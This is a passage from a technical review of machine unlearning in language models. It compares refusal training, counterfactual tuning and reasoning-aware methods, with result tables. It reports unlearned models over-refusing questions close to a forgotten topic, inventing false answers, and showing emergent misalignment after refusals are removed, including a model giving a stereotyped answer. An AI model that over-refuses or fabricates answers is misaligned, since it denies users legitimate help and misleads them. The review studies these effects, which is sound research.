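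Part of GradDiff's gain may come from a lower learning rate rather than from the questions. Peleg and colleagues tuned each method separately for the two kinds of data, and the learning rate they chose for GradDiff on SUITE was a tenth of the one they chose for the other data. The lower rate would probably have reduced the damage with either set. JensUn's smaller gain is better evidence that the data helped, because its learning rate was higher on SUITE.

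It's also unclear which questions matter most. Peleg and colleagues describe same-word questions as essential, but when they trained their own method, JensUn++, without them, average retention fell only from 50.5% to 49.5%, and accuracy on the same-word test rose from 62% to 68%. They suggest that other training questions, such as those in tier 0, already use the word "Challenger" harmlessly. Leaving out the same-pattern questions lowered average retention the most, to 48.5%, but that is a difference of only about 13 questions in 650.

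### JensUn++ and its limits

JensUn++ trains the model to answer forget questions with a short refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." In half of the training examples the refusal comes at once, and in the rest it follows the first few tokens of the true answer, so the model learns to break off even after starting to reveal a fact. On retain questions, the method keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original's. It balances the two losses at each step:

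$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+10^{-5}}$$

The vectors g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the logits. Early in training, g_f is large and g_r is small, so α scales down the forget loss to keep it from dominating. The method also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same form, so that form alone does not distinguish them. Peleg and colleagues also use this pairing for the other methods.

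Even on the older data, the model unlearned with JensUn++ matched the original model's accuracy on same-word and same-pattern questions, at 70% and 36% respectively. This counts against the claim by Dang and colleagues that current unlearning methods inherently make models vulnerable to forget words. But the same model got every tier 0 question wrong, failing to distinguish the shuttle's first flight from its last even though it could distinguish the shuttle from Challenger Deep.

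With SUITE training, Peleg and colleagues made three models forget all four topics at once. Each cell shows the score before and after.

| Model | Facts revealed | Same pattern | Same word | Tier 0 | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% → 8% | 38.5% → 37.8% | 64% → 66% | 44% → 36% | 53.2% → 51.9% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 88% → 0% | 33.5% → 35% | 63.5% → 60% | 38.7% → 22.7% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
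| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% → 10% | 33.5% → 32.2% | 59% → 70% | 40% → 33.3% | 52% → 52.6% |

Wording did little damage here. Qwen's gain on same-word questions is unlikely to reflect new knowledge. The researchers cut answers off after 50 tokens, so training that encouraged brief replies may have helped. Accuracy on the closest knowledge still fell, and Ministral lost two fifths of its accuracy in tier 0. Needless refusals can also leave accuracy unchanged. After forgetting the four topics one after another, Llama refused to say what material covered the orbiter's nose cap. The original model had answered that question wrongly, so the refusal did not lower the score.

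The SUITE results also depend on someone predicting which words and patterns need protection. The test questions are new, but the same-word and same-pattern ones are the same kinds of questions used in training. Writing such questions is manageable for 25 facts about a shuttle accident, but a forget set of biology papers contains thousands of technical terms, many of which also appear in ordinary questions about health.

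## Invented answers, needless refusals and misaligned behaviour

A model that can no longer give a forgotten answer still has to output something. GA, NPO and RMU don't specify what that should be. Refusal training and counterfactual tuning train the model to give a specific replacement, but it can then start refusing or inventing answers to questions unrelated to the target.

### When training specifies no replacement

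Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, removed WMDP's hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B and studied what the models produced in its place. In one example, about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the model made up a description of the drug after RMU and repeated abnormal tokens after NPO. In the main comparison, the RMU model refused or expressed uncertainty on 1.4% of questions about the forgotten material, compared with 1.9% for the original model.

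Multiple-choice tests can hide this problem. When Gu and colleagues added a fifth option meaning "I don't know", models trained with GA-type methods chose it often. They also chose it often when the researchers changed its text to "I like the weather in California", so they had learned to avoid the first four positions rather than to admit ignorance. When the options appeared in random order, the NPO model picked the "I don't know" option 19% of the time and the weather remark 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

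Unlearning can also make a model invent answers about facts it should keep. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that several standard methods often replaced correct details about TOFU's retained authors with generic or made-up ones.

Whether an invented answer about the target itself is a fault depends on the standard. A model that never saw an author may also guess when asked about him. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* that TOFU's forgetting score rewards an unlearned model for resembling one that never saw the target, so it can penalize a model that refuses or says very little. They argue that refusing is the better outcome in medicine or law.

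### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refuse}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid q)\big]$$

where q is a question about the target and r is a refusal. A model that refuses every question satisfies this loss perfectly, so only the retain data can teach it which questions to answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws its refusals from a pool of 100 phrasings so that the model doesn't fixate on one. That varies how the model refuses but not which questions it refuses.

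The push fades as the refusal becomes likely, but at the start of training it is close to its maximum. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, calculate its size for a refusal token with probability p. Their method, JensUn, replaces the usual loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total push on the logits is

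$$2(1-p)\ \ \text{(usual loss)},\qquad p(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}\ \ \text{(JensUn)}$$

With p at 0.01, the usual loss gives 1.98 and JensUn gives about 0.05. A retain term that compares the model with its original version has no effect at this point, because the model has not yet changed. In the experiment, the usual loss reduced the quality of general answers early in training and the quality never recovered, whereas it stayed stable under JensUn.

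A refusal is also weak evidence of what the model knows. Gu and colleagues found that a refusal-trained model often said "I don't know" to open questions on hazardous biology but still answered many of the multiple-choice versions correctly. They then applied refusal training to a model that had already been through RMU. It refused 63% of the questions, but when they asked again, it refused only 26% both times.

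Their own method, ReVa, replaces RMU's random direction with one that the model uses when it refuses. Applied after RMU, it made the model refuse 61% of questions, and the model refused 45% both times. Applied after BLUR, the figures were 64% and 63%. Both models still chose "I don't know" on less than 10% of multiple-choice questions, so the refusals did not carry over well to that format.

### Refusals near the edge of the forgotten topic

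Over-refusal means that a model declines questions it should answer. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, give the example of a model that is meant to forget Harry Potter but also refuses questions about *Fantastic Beasts*. They measured over-refusal with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to the one being forgotten, with a refusal among the options.

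The refusal-trained model learned to refuse forget questions and answer the others. DUET trains a model to imitate a copy that follows written instructions about what to refuse. NGDiff balances the sizes of the forget and retain gradients. The table gives accuracy on neighbouring subjects for two targets, and MMLU for the first.

| Method | Neighbours of Harry Potter | MMLU after forgetting Harry Potter | Neighbours of hazardous computer security |
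|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3% | 60.8% | 96.3% |
| Refusal training | 50.7% | 50.2% | 95.3% |
| DUET | 26.8% | 49.9% | 95.3% |
| NGDiff | 37.7% | 60.8% | 90.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 58.5% | 59.2% | 88.8% |

NGDiff lost almost 20 points on material closely related to Harry Potter, while its MMLU score did not change. DUET lost 30 points, but the instructed copy it was trained to imitate also scored 26.8%. The instructions had already failed to separate what the model should forget from what it should keep, and training reproduced that error.

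Some of these losses may be wrong answers rather than refusals. Choosing "I do not know" lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, and Zhong and colleagues do not report the two separately. Refusal training also did much less damage on topics close to computer security, where it lowered accuracy by only one point. Zhong and colleagues' own method, which trains on paired examples from either side of the boundary, lost no accuracy on topics close to Harry Potter, but it lost 7.5 points on those close to computer security, more than any other trained model they compared.

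### Training the model to give invented answers

Counterfactual tuning uses the same kind of loss with a false answer ã as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cf}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde a\mid q)\big]$$

Some versions train the model on whole passages of invented biography instead of questions and answers. The appeal is that the model keeps responding normally and isn't taught to refuse.

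Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, tested this promise on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with the 200 public figures of RWKU as targets. They compared methods by their Retain Cost, the accuracy lost on the retain set for each unit of accuracy lost on the forget set:

$$C_r=\frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

On Llama, GA cut accuracy by 0.455 on the forget set and 0.128 on the retain set, so its Retain Cost is 0.128/0.455 = 0.28. Counterfactual tuning on invented passages (CFT) cut accuracy by 0.299 on the forget set and 0.389 on the retain set. Its Retain Cost is therefore 1.30, meaning it damaged the knowledge it was supposed to preserve more than the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

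The table also shows how often each model avoided inventing things on HaluEval, a general test of hallucination (made-up content). The DPO methods train the model to prefer a refusal or an invented passage to its original answer. AltPO does the same with several alternative answers to each question.

| Method | Trained to give | Retain Cost, Llama | Retain Cost, Mistral | No hallucination, Llama | No hallucination, Mistral |
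|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| GA | Nothing specified | 0.28 | 0.45 | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| NPO | Nothing specified | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| Refusal training | Refusals | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| DPO with refusals | Refusals | 0.54 | 0.58 | 91.8% | 71.5% |
| DPO with inventions | Inventions | 0.92 | 0.91 | 44.9% | 33.5% |
| CFT | Inventions | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38.2% | 70.6% |
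| AltPO | Inventions | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45.4% | 56.6% |

The three methods that train on invented text all have a higher Retain Cost than the other four, but AltPO's is only slightly higher than that of DPO with refusals. AltPO also produced the most forgetting on Llama. The other two train on whole invented passages and have very high Retain Costs, so the format of the data may matter as well as its falsehood.

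The ratio magnifies damage when a model forgets little, because it divides by the amount forgotten. CFT, for example, lowered Mistral's accuracy on the target by only 0.147.

### Contradictions among the invented facts

Ye and colleagues blame much of the damage on invented facts that contradict each other. One passage may have Stephen King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Training on each passage raises the probability of its city and lowers that of the other, so the updates partly cancel on King's birthplace but still disturb the rest of the model. Contradictions can also be indirect. If a program changes King's father and grandfather independently, the result may be an impossible family.

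The researchers looked for such conflicts by comparing the gradients of pairs of passages about the same person. Opposing gradients have a negative cosine similarity. Fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of invented ones.

They then built a consistent version of the training data. A language model wrote one invented profile for each person, with details that agreed, such as a birthplace in the right country, and generated 500 passages from it. A program rejected any passage that departed from the profile. The average similarity rose to 0.694, and negative pairs almost disappeared. Part of that rise may come from repetition, since 500 passages based on one short profile will resemble each other.

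Training Llama on the consistent passages improved forgetting but did not reduce the damage:

| Training passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 48.8% | 57.2% | 63.4% | 47.5% |
| 90% consistent | 50.9% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 47.8% |
| Fully consistent | 37.6% | 56.6% | 62.3% | 44.1% |

Assuming the original model scored about 92% on both sets, as in the main comparison, the Retain Cost fell from 0.80 to 0.65. All of that improvement came from extra forgetting, because the model lost about 35 points on people it was supposed to remember, with or without contradictions. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, was lower with the consistent passages.

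Training settings or chance may affect Retain Cost more than the contradictions do. CFT on unconstrained passages had a Retain Cost of 1.30 in the main comparison but 0.80 here, a larger difference than switching to consistent passages made. Writing and checking the consistent passages also takes extra work by a language model, which GA and refusal training don't need.

### Inventions that spread to other subjects

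Ye and colleagues use the term *hallucination spillover* for a rise in invented answers on subjects unrelated to the target. They measure it with the Hallucination Cost, which is the fall in the rate of answers without hallucination divided by the fall in forget accuracy. CFT reduced Llama's rate of answers without hallucination by 0.326, from 0.708 to 0.382, and its forget accuracy by 0.299. This gives a Hallucination Cost of about 1.09, although the paper prints 1.235. For GA, the falls were 0.051 and 0.455, which gives 0.11.

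Their explanation is that the model learns a general habit of making things up about people. Every update rewards a fluent false statement about a famous person, and this habit would lower the loss just as well as a false belief about that one person. Refusal training has the same weakness, since refusing everything also lowers the loss.

A model may also give more false answers because it has lost the true ones. Ye and colleagues try to define hallucination separately from lost knowledge, but their formula counts any increase in wrong answers. Their results for Mistral allow a rough check. GA, refusal training and CFT each lowered Mistral's retain accuracy by about 24 or 25 points, but the rate without hallucination fell by 5 points with GA, 6 with refusal training and 11 with CFT. This suggests that training on invented answers increases hallucination beyond the effect of lost knowledge.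 However, the evidence is mixed, because DPO with refusals also lowered the rate by 10 points despite a smaller loss of retained knowledge.

The refusal-trained Llama models seem to have become more truthful, with 85% and 92% of their responses free of hallucination. Ye and colleagues suspect that this comes from the way HaluEval scores responses, because a refusal makes no false claim. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 falsely. If after refusal training it answers 50 correctly and 10 falsely, and refuses 40, its hallucination-free rate rises from 70% to 90%, even though it gives 20 fewer correct answers. A test that counts correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would avoid this problem. On Mistral, however, refusal training lowered the rate.

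Ye and colleagues consider spillover more serious than over-refusal. They argue that developers can partly correct over-refusal with further training on unrelated questions, whereas improving truthfulness takes a lot of work. They did not compare the two repairs. They also did not report HaluEval scores for the model trained on consistent invented answers, so it's unknown whether removing the contradictions reduces spillover. Still, users have a reason to agree with them, because a plausible false answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

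### Forgetting a fact and admitting it

A better target would be a model that has lost the fact and says that it doesn't know. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, call this "honest ignorance" and use separate losses to train the forgetting and the refusal. One loss applies an NPO-style penalty only to the words that carry the fact, such as a person's name. Another trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that is instructed to say the information is unavailable. The researchers block the forgotten words from the copy's predictions, because the copy might otherwise complete a half-written name and cause the model to relearn it. A third loss preserves answers about people the model is not meant to forget.

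In a test of the method on invented people with photographs, the overlap between Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to open-ended questions and the forgotten answers fell from 0.60 to zero. The model's multiple-choice accuracy on retained people rose from 42% to 44%.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell from 49% to 1.7%, far below what guessing would give. Unless the model was refusing to choose, it had probably learned to avoid the right answer. Chen and colleagues had said in advance that the true answer should not end up in last place, because a model that reliably avoids an answer still carries information about it. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on a separate test set fell from 61% to 40%, so much of that knowledge remained accessible.

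### Removing refusals in one domain

Researchers have found that training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning could have a similar effect.

They collected prompts about physical dangers that Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B refused to answer, and used the models' own refusals as the forget set for NPO. They wanted the models to comply in that one domain, which they call safety, and keep refusing in six others. A developer might want this when a general rule gets in the way, as a ban on medical advice would in a medical chatbot. The table gives the percentage of refusals, except for bias and toxicity, where it gives the percentage of answers that a judge model found free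 of either. "Repaired" models were also trained on a retain set.

| Domain | Mistral, before | After | Repaired | Qwen, before | After | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94 | 37 | 41 | 98 | 18 | 16 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 70 | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Bias | 97 | 40 | 57 | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 97 | 94 | 100 | 71 | 83 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 17 | 26 | 42 | 33 | 38 |
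| Privacy | 28 | 10 | 18 | 32 | 25 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 17 | 33 | 35 | 7 | 12 |

Refusals in cybersecurity fell at least as much as those in the target domain. Qwen also became more likely to stereotype. When a user asked which of two friends was a religious extremist, the original model rejected the premise, but the altered one named the Muslim friend. MMLU scores did not reveal these changes, falling by about one point for Mistral and 0.2 points for Qwen.

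Removing cybersecurity refusals had a narrower effect. Mistral's refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64%, and Qwen's from 98% to 91%, with smaller changes in most other domains.

The repair used a retain set of ordinary harmless instructions and refusals from the other domains. It fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of what the model had lost on bias. Qwen recovered only about half of its cybersecurity refusals.

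These experiments removed a safety behaviour rather than knowledge, so they do not show that making a model forget virology or a public figure would have the same effect. Refusals in different domains probably depend on some of the same internal features, and NPO weakened those features directly. Mushtaq and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral before any unlearning. The activation direction for safety overlapped with those for all the other domains, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with the one for safety. The damage later spread in much the same pattern. A forget set of biology papers contains no refusals, so there is no comparable reason to expect that unlearning it would weaken refusals.

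Some of the lost refusals were needless. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 52% to 11%.

### How robust emergent misalignment is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B in alternating stages on risky and sound financial advice. At regular intervals during each stage, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the coherent answers that a judge model rated as badly misaligned. Training on risky advice produced such answers. Just 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to eliminate them, and further training on risky advice no longer had this effect.

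Most of this apparent cure came from the sound advice being much longer than the risky advice in the training answers. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but is brittle and depends heavily on superficial features of the data.

This weakens any broad claim that narrow training turns a model malicious, but it does not refute the results on removing refusals. Rao and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmless questions, and saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests. Mushtaq and colleagues mostly counted refusals of harmful requests, and their training directly targeted those refusals in one domain. The spread they found to other domains is closer to a ripple effect than to a change in the model's overall character.

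Emergent misalignment itself may work in a similar way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models gave more malicious answers to prompts whose representations in the original model lay closer to the harmful training data. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 model and dataset combinations. They found no general misalignment direction that carried over from one model to another.

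## Loss of reasoning ability in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. The trace helps most on problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics, but it also makes unlearning harder. Training has to remove the targeted information from the trace as well as the answer, and this can impair the model's reasoning about other subjects.

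*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a question about viral genetics. After unlearning with RMU, the model concluded in its reasoning trace that option C was correct, but then answered A. On a multiple-choice test this counts as forgetting, although anyone who reads the trace learns the answer.

The second difficulty arises because reasoning traces on different subjects share many of the same steps. A model restates the question, compares the options and checks for mistakes whether the subject is a virus or geometry. Training it against traces about viruses can therefore weaken its reasoning about geometry.

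It's hard to make a model unlearn one branch of mathematics without damaging its ability in others. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), gradient ascent, used to unlearn probability, geometry and number theory, lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on those topics by 15 points. Accuracy also fell by 10.5 points on other mathematical topics and by 6 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Adding a retain term prevented most of this damage, but it also prevented the forgetting, as the model still solved 44 of the 150 target problems, compared with 45 before unlearning.

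Damage that barely affects a short answer could also ruin a long calculation, because errors can accumulate over many steps. If a model gets each of 100 steps right with probability 99.9%, it completes the whole solution correctly about 90% of the time. At 99% per step, that falls to about 37%. This is only a rough guide, because real models catch some of their own mistakes.

### Mathematics scores after RMU and NPO

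Wang and colleagues used two models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller open models on the output of its reasoning model R1. One is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the other is a Qwen model with 14 billion. The forget set was WMDP's biology papers and the retain set was general Wikipedia text.

Wang and colleagues tested reasoning with AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH-500 (500 problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). They also used o3-mini to judge reasoning traces on WMDP questions. A trace counted as leaking if it supplied relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. All figures are percentages, and R²MU is their proposed remedy.

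| Model and method | Leaking traces | WMDP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| R²MU, no reasoning protection | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.6 |
| R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
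| RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| NPO | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| R²MU, no reasoning protection | 0.8 | 31.0 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 0 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

RMU clearly damaged the Qwen model's reasoning. The model lost 21 points on MATH-500, or about 105 problems, but only 5 points on MMLU. The Llama model lost 7 points on MMLU, but its MATH-500 score did not fall and its AIME loss amounts to about two problems. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a forget set of unsafe requests, RMU again lowered the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by about 21 points, and lowered the Llama model's by less than one. The two models differ in family as well as size, so the results don't show that larger models lose more reasoning ability.

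NPO reduced the Qwen model's scores to zero on all three tests. Guessing on GPQA would have scored about 25%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers, not just lost mathematical skill.

Wang and colleagues also tried two simple ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of the traces. One starts each response with an empty reasoning section to make the model go straight to the answer, but on biology questions the models often reasoned anyway. The other penalizes words such as "wait" and "but" during unlearning. Neither reduced leakage by more than four points compared with RMU alone, and the word penalty lowered each model's MATH-500 score by another six points.

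### How R²MU works

R²MU, short for reasoning-aware representation misdirection for unlearning, extends RMU to the traces. The training program cuts each forget text into N pieces, adds a cue to each that makes the model start reasoning, and collects the traces r₁ to r_N. It then pushes the activations on those traces towards RMU's random vector. To protect reasoning in general, it also holds the activations on a set M of worked mathematics solutions close to their original values. The full loss is

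$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_\theta(r_i)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{r\in M}\lVert h_\theta(r)-h_0(r)\rVert^2$$

The α term removes the target from the traces, and the β term protects reasoning. The versions without protection in the table omit the β term, so they show how much damage the α term does by itself. The Llama model scored zero on every reasoning test, although its MMLU score was within half a point of RMU's. Testers usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model can do reasonably well without being able to write a coherent solution.

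With both weights set to 1, R²MU restored most of the lost reasoning ability. But the result depends on β. With β at 0.25, the Llama model scored only 40% on MATH-500.

The scores may also overstate how broadly R²MU protects reasoning, because the protected text and two of the three tests are mathematics. The recovery on GPQA suggests that the benefit extends to other science questions. MMLU scores hardly recovered, so R²MU still reduces general knowledge, as RMU does.

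### Loops on forget prompts

An R²MU model often produces nonsense when asked about the forgotten topic. One of the traces Wang and colleagues print includes "Wait, no, no, what is it? No, what is it". Their judge's instructions group repetition with irrelevant content, which counts as successful forgetting. The 1% leakage rate therefore doesn't distinguish sensible traces that avoid the topic from broken ones.

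In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) measured how often a reasoning model's responses collapse after unlearning. They used R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces added, to make the 8B Llama model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors. The unlearning method R²MU removed every forgotten fact from the answers, but the responses to 95%, 100% and 99.3% of the forget prompts, respectively, collapsed. In their example, the trace repeats a few tokens, never reaches the marker that closes the reasoning, and leads to no answer.

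These figures cover only questions about the forgotten authors, and a model can loop on those while still solving equations. Wang and colleagues' R²MU models produced gibberish about viruses but solved 84% and 91% of the MATH-500 problems. A developer removing weapons knowledge may not mind gibberish in reply to a dangerous question. But when the aim is to delete data, gibberish is a clear failure, because a model retrained without that data would still answer coherently.

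Maccoby and Wang also found damage beyond the forget prompts. R²MU cut their utility score on questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. They used the settings that Wang and colleagues had chosen for other data, so better tuning might reduce both problems. Still, *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar breakdowns. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how natural and well-formed the responses to forget prompts were, R²MU scored 0.02 to 0.03 on the 8B model and 0.17 to 0.30 on the 14B model. Yan, Zhou and colleagues found that R²MU shifts the model's predictions at the end of the trace, at the closing marker and at the start of the answer, which would explain why the model often fails to finish.

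### A damaged starting model

R-TOFU's utility score contains no mathematics, so it can miss a loss of reasoning. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) added the math test GSM8K and found that R-TOFU's public 8B model scored zero on it before any unlearning. That model also scored 23.6% on MMLU, about the level of guessing. Maccoby and Wang used the same model for their main results, so those results can't show whether any method preserves mathematical ability.

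Li, Chen and Ding trained a stronger starting model, which scored 61.7% on GSM8K. R²MU reduced this to between 49% and 57%, depending on the size of the forget set. Their own method, CiPO, left it at 56% to 61%. CiPO trains the model to prefer an invented reasoning trace and answer over its current response, so it carries the risks of counterfactual training.

The other six methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and three kinds of refusal training, all scored zero on GSM8K after forgetting 1% of the authors. NPO's utility score on R-TOFU fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so the damage would have seemed modest from that score alone.

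Those zeros need checking, however. All six models scored about 24% on MMLU, and the refusal-trained ones had a perplexity of roughly 480 to 590 on Wikipedia text. The damaged public model has almost the same results, with 23.6% on MMLU and a perplexity of 603. Li, Chen and Ding state that they used their own starting model throughout, so the resemblance may come from similar training settings. Either way, the zeros may not measure the cost of forgetting alone. The NPO result from Wang and colleagues is separate evidence that such a collapse can happen.

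Another test used questions about real public figures. On the Llama model, R²MU lowered accuracy on retained questions from 79% to 70%. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 78% to 26%, and the model stopped writing a reasoning trace. CiPO scored 81% on the Llama model and 74% on the DeepSeek model. R²MU's protection evidently doesn't transfer reliably to other models and forget sets.

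### Models that reason about images

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning also damages reasoning in models that answer questions about pictures of people. They added reasoning traces to an existing benchmark with four groups of questions: the forget set, altered versions of it, retained people and real celebrities. A judge model evaluated each trace three times, and the majority verdict determined whether the reasoning counted as valid and supported by the evidence. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, every method that changed the parameters lowered the share of valid traces in all four groups. R²MU severely damaged reasoning, and models treated with it often repeated "wait" or "thinking" in their traces.

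This measures whether the model reasons soundly from a picture and a profile, and gives little evidence about mathematical reasoning. Some of the decline on the forget set is hard to interpret, since a model that has lost a fact can no longer reason from it. The decline on retained people and celebrities is better evidence that unlearning harms reasoning.

R-MUSE tries to preserve reasoning by adjusting the model's activations while it answers, without changing its parameters. It finds a direction in the activations that shifts the model from recalling a fact to refusing, then removes the part of it that overlaps with directions associated with step-by-step reasoning. On the Qwen model, R-MUSE lowered accuracy on the forget set's multiple-choice questions from 61% to 33%, while accuracy on questions about people the model was meant to remember stayed at 54%.

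Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) got very different results in a later study, *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*. They wrote their own traces for the same underlying benchmark and tested both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. R-MUSE preserved utility but caused almost no forgetting, and leakage in the traces fell only from 99% to 96%. R²MU cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 68.9 to 19.4 for people the model was meant to remember. In the earlier study, R²MU had lowered a similar score on the same model only from 63.2 to 60.0.

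Much of the difference in R²MU's damage between the two studies probably comes from how strongly each team applied unlearning. R²MU cut overlap on the forget set from 73.1 to 17.4 in the later study, but only from 64.5 to 56.0 in the earlier one. The new method that Li, Tan and colleagues propose is a compromise, reducing leakage to 35% while keeping a retain score of 59.4. It showed the same general pattern on R1-Onevision-7B-RL, a model trained specifically for reasoning.

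### Two remedies that give the model a way to finish

REDaCT and GUARD both teach the model what to write once it reaches forgotten material, so that the trace can end normally.

REDaCT works while the model is answering and does not change its parameters. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning trace for facts the model is meant to forget. When it finds one, REDaCT cuts the trace just before that sentence and inserts a short series of learned vectors that steer the model towards a refusal. On R-TOFU, the model refused every forget prompt coherently, and utility stayed between 0.771 and 0.786, compared with 0.787 for the original model. REDaCT increased response time by 5.9% on forget prompts and 0.8% on retain prompts.

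REDaCT should preserve mathematical ability as long as its classifier raises no false alarms. The classifier raised none on the retain set, but Maccoby and Wang did not test mathematics. The method protects only a model that the developer hosts, because the facts remain in the parameters and anyone with a copy of the model could run it without the classifier.

GUARD changes the model's parameters. It collects traces in which the model reveals the information to be forgotten, and another language model rewrites them so that the reasoning becomes uncertain and ends in a refusal. GUARD then learns a set of guiding vectors that make the unchanged model follow the rewritten traces, and trains the model to behave the same way without the vectors. On questions the model should still answer, it keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

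Yan and colleagues tested the 8B model's reasoning after it unlearned 5% of R-TOFU's authors and, separately, after training on unsafe requests from the STAR-1 collection. BBH is a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The scores are percentages.

| Method | MATH-500, R-TOFU | BBH, R-TOFU | GPQA, R-TOFU | MATH-500, STAR-1 | BBH, STAR-1 | GPQA, STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 52 | 37 | 55 | 52 | 37 |
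| Gradient ascent | 42 | 46 | 36 | 48 | 22 | 22 |
| Refusal training | 47 | 56 | 31 | 50 | 26 | 27 |
| R²MU | 47 | 40 | 30 | 47 | 40 | 30 |
| GUARD | 53 | 54 | 34 | 54 | 56 | 33 |

GUARD lost only one or two points on MATH-500 and three or four on GPQA, which is the best direct evidence that a parameter update can spare general reasoning. The comparison with R²MU is less reliable because R²MU's scores are identical for two different forget sets, which suggests an error or that a single model was used for both. The original model's 55% on MATH-500 is also far below the 86% that Wang and colleagues report for the same 8B model. If Yan and colleagues used a shorter limit on answer length, their test may have missed damage to long solutions.

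GUARD also produces less complete forgetting than R²MU. On the 5% forget set, it scored 0.62 out of 1 for removing facts from the trace, compared with 0.93 for R²MU. Some of GUARD's advantage in reasoning may therefore come from weaker unlearning.

The evidence for both remedies comes from small models. Maccoby and Wang tested REDaCT on DeepSeek's distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues applied GUARD to the 8B and 14B versions, but reported results on mathematics and other reasoning tests only for the 8B model. The 14B model, which lost 21 points on MATH-500 under RMU, would be a harder test.

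## Damage that builds up over repeated deletion requests

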